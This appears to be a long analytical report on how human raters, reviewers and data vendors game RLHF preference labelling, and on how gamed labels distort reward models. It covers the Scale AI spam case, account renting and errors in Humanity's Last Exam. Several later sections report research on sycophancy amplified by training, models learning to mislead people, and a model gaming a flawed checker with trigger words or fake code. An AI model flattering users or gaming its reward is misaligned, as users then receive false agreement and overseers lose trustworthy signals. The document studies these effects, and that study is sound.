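The review covered 346 papers, but that figure isn't a count of studies that support its conclusion. It grouped the papers by theme and didn't combine their results into a single estimate. It also overstates the case in claiming that high agreement requires removing dissenting annotators or labels, because people given a clear question with a plain answer often agree without any pressure.

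Many annotation tasks do need consistency. Eva, who founded the Bulgarian company, told Miceli and colleagues that bad labels come less from laziness than from two people interpreting the same thing differently. Her annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars, apparently for software that would process insurance claims. If they disagreed about where a scratch ended or how severe it was, the labels would be of little use to the client. A dissenting label is also a mistake when annotators label street scenes for self-driving cars, and a Venezuelan worker who did this said her trainers had warned that marking a police car as an ordinary car could cause a terrible accident.

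Coyne says that whether to score raters on agreement depends on what the developer wants their judgement for. A question about the right dose of a drug has a correct answer, so agreement among knowledgeable raters who each looked it up is some evidence that they have found it. Developers may reasonably want raters to apply the company's taste when judging whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and then it makes sense to check raters against the developers. But if the developer wants to know whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats offensive words from popular music, it is trying to measure the spread of opinion, and removing the dissenters would make that measurement wrong.

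A single preference label usually mixes all these questions. A rater comparing two answers about a drug may weigh the dose, the tone and an offensive remark, then record her overall judgment in one click. If she disagrees with her peers, the vendor can't tell whether she got the dose wrong or merely likes a plainer style. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and checking each in a way that suits it. He accepts that this would cost more, and that developers would still have to decide how much each quality counts. But a rater could then disagree with the others about tone without lowering her accuracy score, and a rater with no settled opinion on tone would have less reason to copy the others.

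## Do reviewers, vendors and task rules add gaming of their own?

A rater's work usually passes through a reviewer, a project manager and a vendor before the developer trains on it. Reviewers have submissions to get through, managers have delivery dates, and vendors earn money on the items their clients accept. They can all meet these targets while letting bad data through.

### What reviewers gain by approving

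Vendors publish little about how they score reviewers, but they can easily track how many submissions a reviewer handles and how often someone more senior overturns her decisions. Suppose 90 of every 100 submissions are sound. A reviewer who approves all 100 without reading them will be right 90 times and finish in minutes. A colleague who spends ten minutes on each and is right 95 times will need almost 17 hours. A manager looking only at these two numbers could easily prefer the first reviewer.

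If the vendor rechecks only certain decisions, reviewers have a reason to favour the other kind. Approving is safer for them when raters can appeal against a rejection but nobody rechecks approvals. If senior staff instead sample the work about to go to the client, they never see rejected work, so it is safer for reviewers to reject anything doubtful, including a careful rater's unusual answer.

Accusations of chatbot use are especially hard to check. According to Cox, reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to tell raters what made them suspicious, since raters who know the signs can hide them. The rule makes sense, but it also prevents an honest rater from answering the specific charge. A second reviewer will probably notice the same signs and uphold the decision, whether or not it was right.

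Some reviewers have done what they now look for in others' work. Bob, the former chatbot user in the thread that Infrapink started, was promoted to a leadership role at Outlier, where he policed others. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a vendor that promotes people for fast, polished work will tend to promote chatbot users. If a third of raters used a chatbot and this made them twice as likely to be promoted, they would make up half of the new reviewers. They might be good at spotting the signs, as Bob may have been, or reluctant to punish others for what they had done themselves.

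### Spam on a Google project

The most detailed public account of a vendor losing control of its workforce is about Scale AI. In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale program that trained Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff the program with experts in the relevant fields, according to Landymore's summary for the news site Futurism, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors instead flooded it with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

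Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid because Scale found it almost impossible to catch them all. Some of those it caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved work on Scale's Remotasks platform, said clients wanted people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also said the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task.

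A delivery deadline could help explain why a project might tolerate spammers. Suppose a manager owes the client 10,000 items a week and has 500 contributors, each producing 20. If she expels 100 spammers, she falls 2,000 items short each week until she replaces them, and the shortfall is obvious by the end of the first week. If she keeps them, the client may take weeks to discover that a fifth of the data is worthless. Landymore doesn't report what targets Scale's managers had, so this is only a possible explanation.

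Scale tried to stop the spam. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text. Business Insider found further signs of a crackdown in 85 Scale documents, which ran to thousands of pages and included lists that labelled workers as "cheating". The lists show whom Scale suspected, but not whether it was right. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* explains that Scale had kept the documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. They also included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, which might have helped someone pass as an expert.

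A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The claim about safeguards may be true even if everything the contractors said is also true, because Scale could have paid for gibberish and then removed it before delivery. The contractors saw what people submitted but not what Google received. Their accounts and the documents are good evidence that spam was a serious problem inside the project, but they don't show how much of it got into Google's training data.

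### Renting an expert's account

Removing everyone in a country punishes honest workers there and gives them a reason to work through someone else's account. Outlier gives them another reason by basing pay on what is customary where people live. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the resulting black market, which its reporters investigated by posing as buyers and account holders on Facebook and WhatsApp.

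To open an account for someone else to use, a trader needs a person with a local phone number and photo ID in a country where pay is high. One trader with a Kenyan number, "Felix", recruited a reporter posing as a resident of Spain. Felix began the application through a residential proxy, which made his traffic appear to come from a Spanish home. This is harder for platforms to detect than a commercial VPN, whose IP addresses they recognise. When Outlier asked for photo ID, the reporters ended the experiment. Felix said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work.

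Another trader offered to sell a reporter an account for $70, saying it paid $35 an hour. After the reporter paid, the trader asked for $30 more, then another $50, and never handed over the account. Other account holders keep their accounts and hire someone else to do the tasks. A Kenyan worker called Victor said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the earnings.

This arrangement defeats screening for expertise because the checks apply to whoever opened the account. A chemist can pass the identity check and any qualifying test, then give the password to someone who has never studied chemistry. The vendor will still credit the labels to a chemist. One man, Mugo, offered the reporters a team to work on maths, physics and chemistry accounts.

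The people doing the work may still be competent. One of them, Jonathan from Nairobi, said he specialised in mathematical problems. Victor claimed skills in maths, chemistry and biology, and said poor work got accounts suspended, which gave him a reason to do the job well. But the developer cannot tell who these people are, or whether three accounts that agree on an answer belong to three independent raters. If one team controls all three, comparing their labels may show only that the team is consistent.

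A supply of replacement accounts also weakens the threat of removal. In the earlier example, a rater gained $30 an hour by skimming and stood to lose $1,000 in future earnings, so a 3% hourly chance of removal was enough to deter her. If she can buy a working account for $100 and start again, the vendor needs a 30% hourly chance of removing her. Buying an account is riskier than this assumes, since sellers may take the money and disappear.

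*AI training is booming*, a Business Insider report, identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering accounts, and Facebook removed about 40 of them for breaking its rules. Some of the accounts were fake, so the number of groups is a poor measure of how many people work under another person's name. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also uses behavioural signals to detect fraud. Traders' complaints suggest these checks catch some of the traders. Mugo said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why.

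### Tasks that pay only when the model fails

Even a vendor that knows who its raters are can reward the wrong thing through the rules of a task. Developers have little use for questions that their models already answer correctly, so they may want raters to write ones that the current model gets wrong. An easy way to enforce this is to test each question on the model and pay only if the model fails.

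A writer can satisfy that rule with a difficult question, an ambiguous one, or one whose reference answer is wrong. In the last case, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, and the writer gets paid. The mistake may be honest, but the rule selects flawed questions whether or not the writer intended the flaw.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong reference answers that no model matches. If the model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the rule accepts the 190 it misses along with the 50 flawed ones, raising the share of flawed questions from 5% to 21%. If a better model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 of them are accepted, and just over half of the accepted set is flawed. The rule therefore produces worse data as models improve, unless someone checks the answers.

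Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models, not training them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and the vendor Scale AI built it with outside contributors. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which appeared in *Nature*.

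Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded and refined the questions, and the organisers chose the winners, so stumping the models was not enough to win a prize.

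But the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. According to an earlier version of the paper, reviewers could skip full verification if it would take more than five minutes. They mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines, so a precise, well-written question with a wrong answer had a reasonable chance of passing.

A small share of wrong reference answers among the attempts could become a much larger share of the questions sent to reviewers. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, and the models failed on all of them, they would account for 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. This is only an illustration, since contributors could try several versions of one question and the reviews must have removed some errors.

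In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse itself estimated that 29% of the answers were contradicted, give or take 3.7 points.

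One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it would behave like a noble gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It blamed the requirement that questions defeat the models for encouraging trick questions like this one. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

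The exam's organisers reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count against an answer, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. For the whole exam, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% from an audit of 200 questions, with a margin of error of about five points either way. They consider this rate normal for a benchmark of its kind.

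They also argue that a lone reviewer can easily be wrong about such specialised questions. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed the official answer. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which an outsider may be unable to look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers had looked for proof that it was correct.

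These are good reasons to consult several experts and hear from the person who wrote the question. But that person may have won money and a co-authorship for it, so their defence should be checked too. Even the organisers' lower figures are enough to affect scores. If 18% of the answers in a subject are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score only 82%. This hardly mattered when the exam came out and leading models scored below 10%, but it matters more as their scores rise.

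Neither audit shows that the requirement to defeat the models caused the errors. Testing that would require checking a sample of the questions that the models answered correctly before submission. If far fewer of those had wrong answers, the rule would be the likely cause. If the error rates were similar, the cause might be that the subjects are hard to write questions about.

After releasing the exam, the organisers launched a bug bounty, inviting the public to report errors, and checked each report themselves. The bounty gives people a reason to look for wrong answers, which the original prizes did not. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones, and they plan a regularly updated version of the exam.

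People who produce or rate training data may also have to make a model fail. A GlobalLogic worker whose projects included Google's Gemini said she occasionally had to "stump the model", according to the Guardian article that Casilli reproduces. These occasional requests don't create the same problem if she gets her hourly pay regardless. But if her pay depends on the model failing, any wrong reference answers she writes could do more harm in training data than in a test, because they can teach the model to give wrong answers instead of only making a correct model look worse than it is.

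### Who pays for bad data

Who bears the cost of a bad answer depends on when someone discovers it. Under Mercor's flat-fee contracts, the rater bears the cost of rejected work, even if the reviewer rejected it by mistake. Under its hourly contracts, the vendor pays for both the poor work and its replacement. Once the developer has accepted the answer, it bears most of the cost.

The inequality that describes a rater's temptation to skim also applies to the vendor. Suppose a vendor has paid $10 for an answer and then finds that it is spam. It can spend another $10 on a replacement, or deliver the spam and hope the client doesn't notice. If the client catches one bad answer in 20, delivering it pays when

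$10 > 0.05 × L

where L is what the vendor loses if the client catches it. Delivering the spam is therefore profitable unless being caught would cost more than $200. A client that merely asks for a replacement imposes a cost of $10, which is no deterrent at all. One that might cancel a contract worth millions imposes a much larger one.

Some vendors depend on very few clients and so have a lot to lose. A study by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, found that a single technology company accounted for 48% of one vendor's profits, Tech Policy Press reports. Clients depend less on any one vendor. Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work, and SOMO says that having several contracts lets big technology companies shop around for the "best deal".

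Competition of this kind improves quality only if the buyer can recognise quality. Suppose one vendor charges $12 an answer and 5% of its answers are bad, while another charges $10 and 30% are bad. The first is better value, at $12.63 per good answer compared with $14.29. But a buyer who can't tell good answers from bad sees only that the second is $2 cheaper. The careful vendor then loses the contract or cuts its checks to match the price.

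In principle, the buyer could avoid this by having an expert check 100 answers from each vendor. She would expect to find about five bad answers from the first vendor and 30 from the second. But checking expert answers takes the same scarce expertise that makes them worth buying, and experts may disagree. On Humanity's Last Exam, the estimated error rate depended on whether one expert's dissent was enough to count an answer as wrong. Many preference labels have no agreed right answer. A buyer who can't judge the contents can still count the items, note whether they arrived on time and calculate how often the raters agreed, but if she pays on those numbers, she is paying mostly for volume.

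A developer can also check the first batch by training a model on it and seeing whether the model improves. This can expose a batch that is mostly bad, but it is much less useful for finding a minority of bad labels or identifying the raters who produced them. By then, the vendor has often already paid those raters.

Scale later lost important clients, but the timing doesn't suggest that spam was the main reason. Google stayed for more than a year after the period that the leaked documents cover, and the two companies parted only after Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut ties within days of that deal, although Scale had accounted for only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work. Google may have received little of the spam, as Scale maintains, or a good deal that it didn't recognise.

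## What does gamed feedback do to a reward model?

Developers normally give every label the same weight when they fit a reward model, whether the rater read both answers or neither. The harm from gamed labels depends on how many there are, and even more on whether they favor the same kind of answer. Random clicks mostly lower the reward model's confidence, while a shortcut that many raters share can teach it the wrong preference.

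### When a quarter of the labels are gamed

Suppose that on a certain kind of question, careful raters choose the longer answer only 40% of the time, because the extra text is usually padding. Now suppose that a quarter of all labels come from raters who don't read the answers. The share of labels favouring the longer answer is

share = (1 − g) × p + g × q

where g is the gamed fraction of the labels, p is how often careful raters choose the longer answer, and q is how often the other raters do.

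If the other raters flip a coin, q is 0.5:

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.425

The shorter answer still wins most comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher. If the other raters always choose the longer answer, q is 1:

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55

Now the longer answer wins, and the reward model learns the opposite of what careful raters prefer, although they supplied three-quarters of the labels.

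Coin-flipping weakens the careful raters' lean, in this case from 10 points to 7.5, but can't reverse a ranking unless it replaces every careful label. The developer can offset this by buying about 1.8 times as many labels. More labels won't help against raters who always choose the longer answer, because a bigger sample only estimates the wrong figure, 55%, more precisely.

Gamed labels most easily reverse the ranking of two answers when careful raters are almost evenly split. If careful raters choose the longer answer 45% of the time, the ranking flips once about 9% of labels come from people who always choose the longer one. If careful raters choose it only 10% of the time, perhaps because it gives the wrong dose of a drug, the ranking doesn't flip until about 44% of labels come from such people. A shortcut shared by many raters may therefore make the reward model wrong about many subtle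 cases even when it is right about obvious ones.

### Why a majority vote may not help

Developers can also ask several raters to judge each comparison and take the majority view. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But voting can't remove the mistakes that raters share when they all judge by length or tone.

Consulting the same chatbot also produces shared mistakes, even if the chatbot is as good a judge as the raters. Suppose the chatbot and five raters are each right 80% of the time, and each rater lets the chatbot decide a third of her comparisons. On 21% of comparisons, at least three raters rely on it, so its choice wins regardless of the other votes. The majority is now right about 90% of the time instead of 94%, which nearly doubles its error rate even though no individual rater has become less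 accurate.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites one that measured this kind of overlap among AI judges. Nine leading AI models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

There is no comparable measurement for people who label preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates the possible effect with a standard formula from survey statistics:

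effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group working under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between labels within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the labels are worth those of about 48 independent raters.

A bias that raters share shifts the average in one direction, whereas correlation alone only makes it less reliable. If stress or a tight deadline shifts a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points, the average moves by three points, and hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't correct the shift.

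### Why the usual test can miss the damage

Developers commonly test a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set some labels aside before training, then check how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. But the held-out labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels, so both sets contain the raters' shared mistakes.

In the example with a quarter of the labels gamed towards length, a reward model that favours the longer answer agrees with 55% of the held-out labels, and one that favours the shorter answer agrees with 45%. If careful raters had produced all the labels, the figures would have been 40% and 60%, so a developer who keeps the model that scores higher on the held-out labels will keep the wrong one.

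Random clicking at least lowers a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, because no model can predict random choices. But if raters all follow the same simple rule, accuracy can rise, because the rule is easy to learn. If every rater always chose the longer answer, a reward model that measured only length would predict their held-out choices with 100% accuracy.

Fresh labels from careful raters would expose this problem, but accuracy has other weaknesses. It depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the test pairs may also differ from the answers that the language model writes during training. In simulated experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model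 trained with it.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that did about equally well on standard tests of reward models. The researchers used each judge to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one copy kept improving. The other's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. The researchers weren't studying gamed labels, but a developer with a damaged reward model could also see good test scores and rising reward.

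### How training magnifies a small lean

A language model in training doesn't copy the raters' preferences in proportion. It moves towards whatever scores highest, held back by the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal solution to this problem, the odds of writing one answer instead of another change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(Δr / λ)

Δr is the first answer's reward score minus the second's, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the running example, assuming that the original model wrote long and short answers equally often and that λ is 0.1.

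| Who supplied the labels | Labels favouring the longer answer | Longer answer's lead in score | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters only | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| A quarter from coin-flippers | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |
| A quarter from raters who always choose the longer answer | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |

A difference of 15 percentage points in the labels becomes one of 86 points in what the model writes. With a λ of 1, the model would write long answers exactly as often as the raters chose them, and smaller values exaggerate the majority's preference. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, and a real model has far more than two possible answers, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

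Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N selection, in which they generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. This tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives top marks to a type of answer that the language model writes once in 100 attempts. If developers generate 64 answers, the one they keep will be of that type 47% of the time. If they generate 256, it will be of that type 92% of the time.

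Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when this kind of amplification happens. Roughly, a behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the scores but doesn't create one, and there is little to amplify if the original model almost never behaves that way.

They tested this on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

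Raters can produce such scores without gaming anything. Shapira and colleagues suggest that they may sincerely like supportive answers or share the user's misconception. But the mathematics is the same if the bias comes from raters who click on the agreeable answer to save time.

Research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also shows that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew towards longer answers in preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for such amplification in reward models by comparing how strongly a feature of style correlates with people's choices and with the models' choices. A much stronger correlation for the models suggests that they have exaggerated a modest pattern in their training labels.

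Removing such a preference afterwards can cause new errors. In work that *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews, balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but it also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people had good reason to want the longer answer.

### Swapped choices and swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how easily errors pass through both the rater and the reward model. In the first experiment, 50 people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons collected by Anthropic. After some of the pairs, the next page showed the answer the rater had chosen and asked the rater to justify the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, it secretly showed the other answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

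Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One person chose an answer explaining how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but was then shown the rejected answer instead, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The justification described the swapped answer in only 42 of the 200 cases. In 69, it matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

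The experiment suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that a rater chose carefully, because people can sincerely justify a choice they never made. The 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels, though, because participants had already chosen before the swap. Professional platforms also often keep both answers on screen, which should make a swap easier to notice.

AI judges had a different weakness. When Wu correctly described a judge's choice and urged it to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time. But when Wu told 15 models that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected, nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time.

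Wu next trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. A coin flip is right half the time, so swapping 30% of the labels adds as much noise as replacing 60% with coin flips, and swapping 50% leaves no information in the labels.

Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average amount by which the preferred answer outscored the other. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this lead in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it in a model with 2 billion.

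Under the Bradley–Terry formula, swapped labels can shrink an answer's lead without changing the ranking. If raters prefer one answer 95% of the time, the fitted scores differ by about three points. Swapping 16% of the labels reduces that answer's win rate to 81% and its lead to 1.4 points. It still scores higher, so the accuracy test counts the comparison as correct.

Accuracy therefore fell slowly, even though Wu tested the models on labels that hadn't been swapped. The small model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10% but generous at 30%. With 50% swapped, the model lost 17.4 points and did no better than chance, so the 4.5-point loss at 30% was about a quarter of the clean model's advantage over chance.

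Some of the damage was easier to see in individual comparisons. With 10% of labels swapped, the small reward model disagreed with the clean version on 11% of test pairs. The correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 for the clean model to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even at 50%, when the labels no longer favoured any kind of answer, the model ranked answers partly by length. Random errors may therefore allow a crude preference to influence scores as the information about quality disappears.

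Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to judge nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the easiest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because a rater who skims will probably get the obvious comparisons right and make most of her mistakes on the difficult ones.

Finally, Wu tested the reward models on best-of-N selection. Another AI model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Wu then graded the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Training on unswapped labels raised the grade by 0.335 over picking at random. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% it was effectively zero. Yet the scores each reward model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

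The grading favours the clean reward model, because the grader was trained on the same labels. The grader also shares any faults in the original HH-RLHF labels, which Anthropic's own researchers agreed with only about 63% of the time. Wu didn't train a language model with the damaged reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a finished chatbot would be.

### Other experiments with spoiled labels

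Several researchers have found that random labeling errors do little harm to reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that performance dropped little until 30–40% of labels had been flipped, though the models' confidence changed before that. On one dataset, their predicted probabilities became more accurate with 30% of labels flipped, because models trained on the clean labels were overconfident.

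*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a dataset of graded preferences. With clean labels, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones reduced the score to 80.4%, and replacing half reduced it to 75.7%. The paper also tested "systematic shift" noise, which moves labels one step up or down the scale and did almost no harm. But shifts up and down were equally likely, so the errors tended to cancel out.

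Random errors did more damage in an earlier Google experiment that also trained the language model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts and hold conversations, then measured how often its answers beat those of the model they had started with. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

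Gao, Alon and Metzler concluded that the number of errors mattered more than their type. But none of the three types they tried favoured a particular feature, such as length. One swapped labels uniformly, another put more errors on close comparisons, and the third added random variation to each answer's score. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that errors do more harm when raters share a bias than when their errors are random.

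By some estimates, real preference data contains enough errors to make these losses serious. The Google researchers cite a finding that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences disagree with a trusted reference, such as an expert's preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF are noisy. Both figures may include honest disagreement as well as carelessness, so neither measures gaming.

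Experiments with deliberately biased ratings are rarer. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a system to predict people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges. The system performed reasonably well when 30% of the ratings contained random errors. It did worse when simulated raters consistently scored too high or too low, and when they used only a narrow part of the scale.

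The most detailed comparison of random and patterned errors comes from training in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks the answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, and made the checker err in various ways. When it randomly accepted some wrong answers or rejected some right ones, training slowed down, but the models mostly reached a similar final score.

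Gupta and Joshi also had the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and improved at arithmetic for a while, then stalled. It got 64% of problems right, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation computer code with invented results, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

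Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the untrained model already behaved in the rewarded way and whether it was usually right when it did. Answers beginning with "Certainly" usually contained sound reasoning, while answers with code usually didn't. The number of errors a checker made at the start was a poor predictor of the result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer initial errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse model.

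Raters who reward a confident tone resemble the checker that accepts "Certainly", except that only some raters would do it. Their effect can still be consistent, because a reward model averages its raters' labels. If a quarter of them favour confidence, the reward model may give every confident answer a small, reliable bonus. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi's trigger word worked only half the time, and they note that the model didn't exploit it.

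Even random errors can be harmful in this kind of training. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72% on a maths test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with none flipped. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports no safe level of error, with measurable losses at 20–30%. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the disagreement to the type of error, because Zhu and Kang's wrong labels followed mistakes the model tended to make.

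Deliberate attacks need far fewer bad labels. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which corrupting 1–5% of preference data meaningfully changed a model's output.

In all these experiments the researchers created the errors themselves, and such errors may not resemble those of paid raters gaming a target. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to swap the winner and loser in a fixed share of pairs chosen at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that real errors depend on what the answers contain. For example, a rater who always chooses the longer answer makes errors only on pairs where the shorter one is better, and gets all of those wrong. Random swaps would spread the same number of errors evenly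 across all pairs, where they would largely cancel out.

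## Can faults in deployed models be traced to gamed ratings?

Users complain that chatbots write too much, flatter them and confidently state falsehoods. Hurried raters could teach a model all three habits by favouring long, agreeable or confident answers without checking them. But raters might also sincerely like such answers, or read them carefully without knowing enough to spot the mistakes. Training can turn even a slight, sincere preference into an obvious fault.

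The labels alone often can't show which explanation is right. Suppose that on questions where extra length adds nothing, raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time. Every rater might have a slight taste for detail. Or nine in ten might have no such taste, while the tenth always clicks on the longer answer:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

A reward model would learn the same preference from both groups. A developer could tell the groups apart from each rater's record, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets don't reliably identify raters. A developer could also study people who have no pay or score to protect. If they show the same preference, gaming isn't needed to explain it.

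### Wordiness

A model can become wordy even when its training ratings come from volunteers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research on a language model trained with a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The language model wrote long answers of reduced quality. People who vote on Stack Exchange have no hourly count of ratings to raise, but they may still skim, so inattention remains a possible cause.

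Even raters who game the system by clicking at random could add to the problem, since random errors strengthened the link between length and reward in Wu's experiment. But training can amplify a small skew, so a very wordy chatbot doesn't imply that many raters were choosing by length.

### Flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of sycophancy, or flattery. The researchers tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all of them tailored their answers to what the user seemed to believe. To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred.

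Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer crowdworkers preferred. But truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Crowdworkers may have favored matching answers because they enjoyed agreement or because they skimmed, and the analysis had no information on pay or time that might separate the two explanations.

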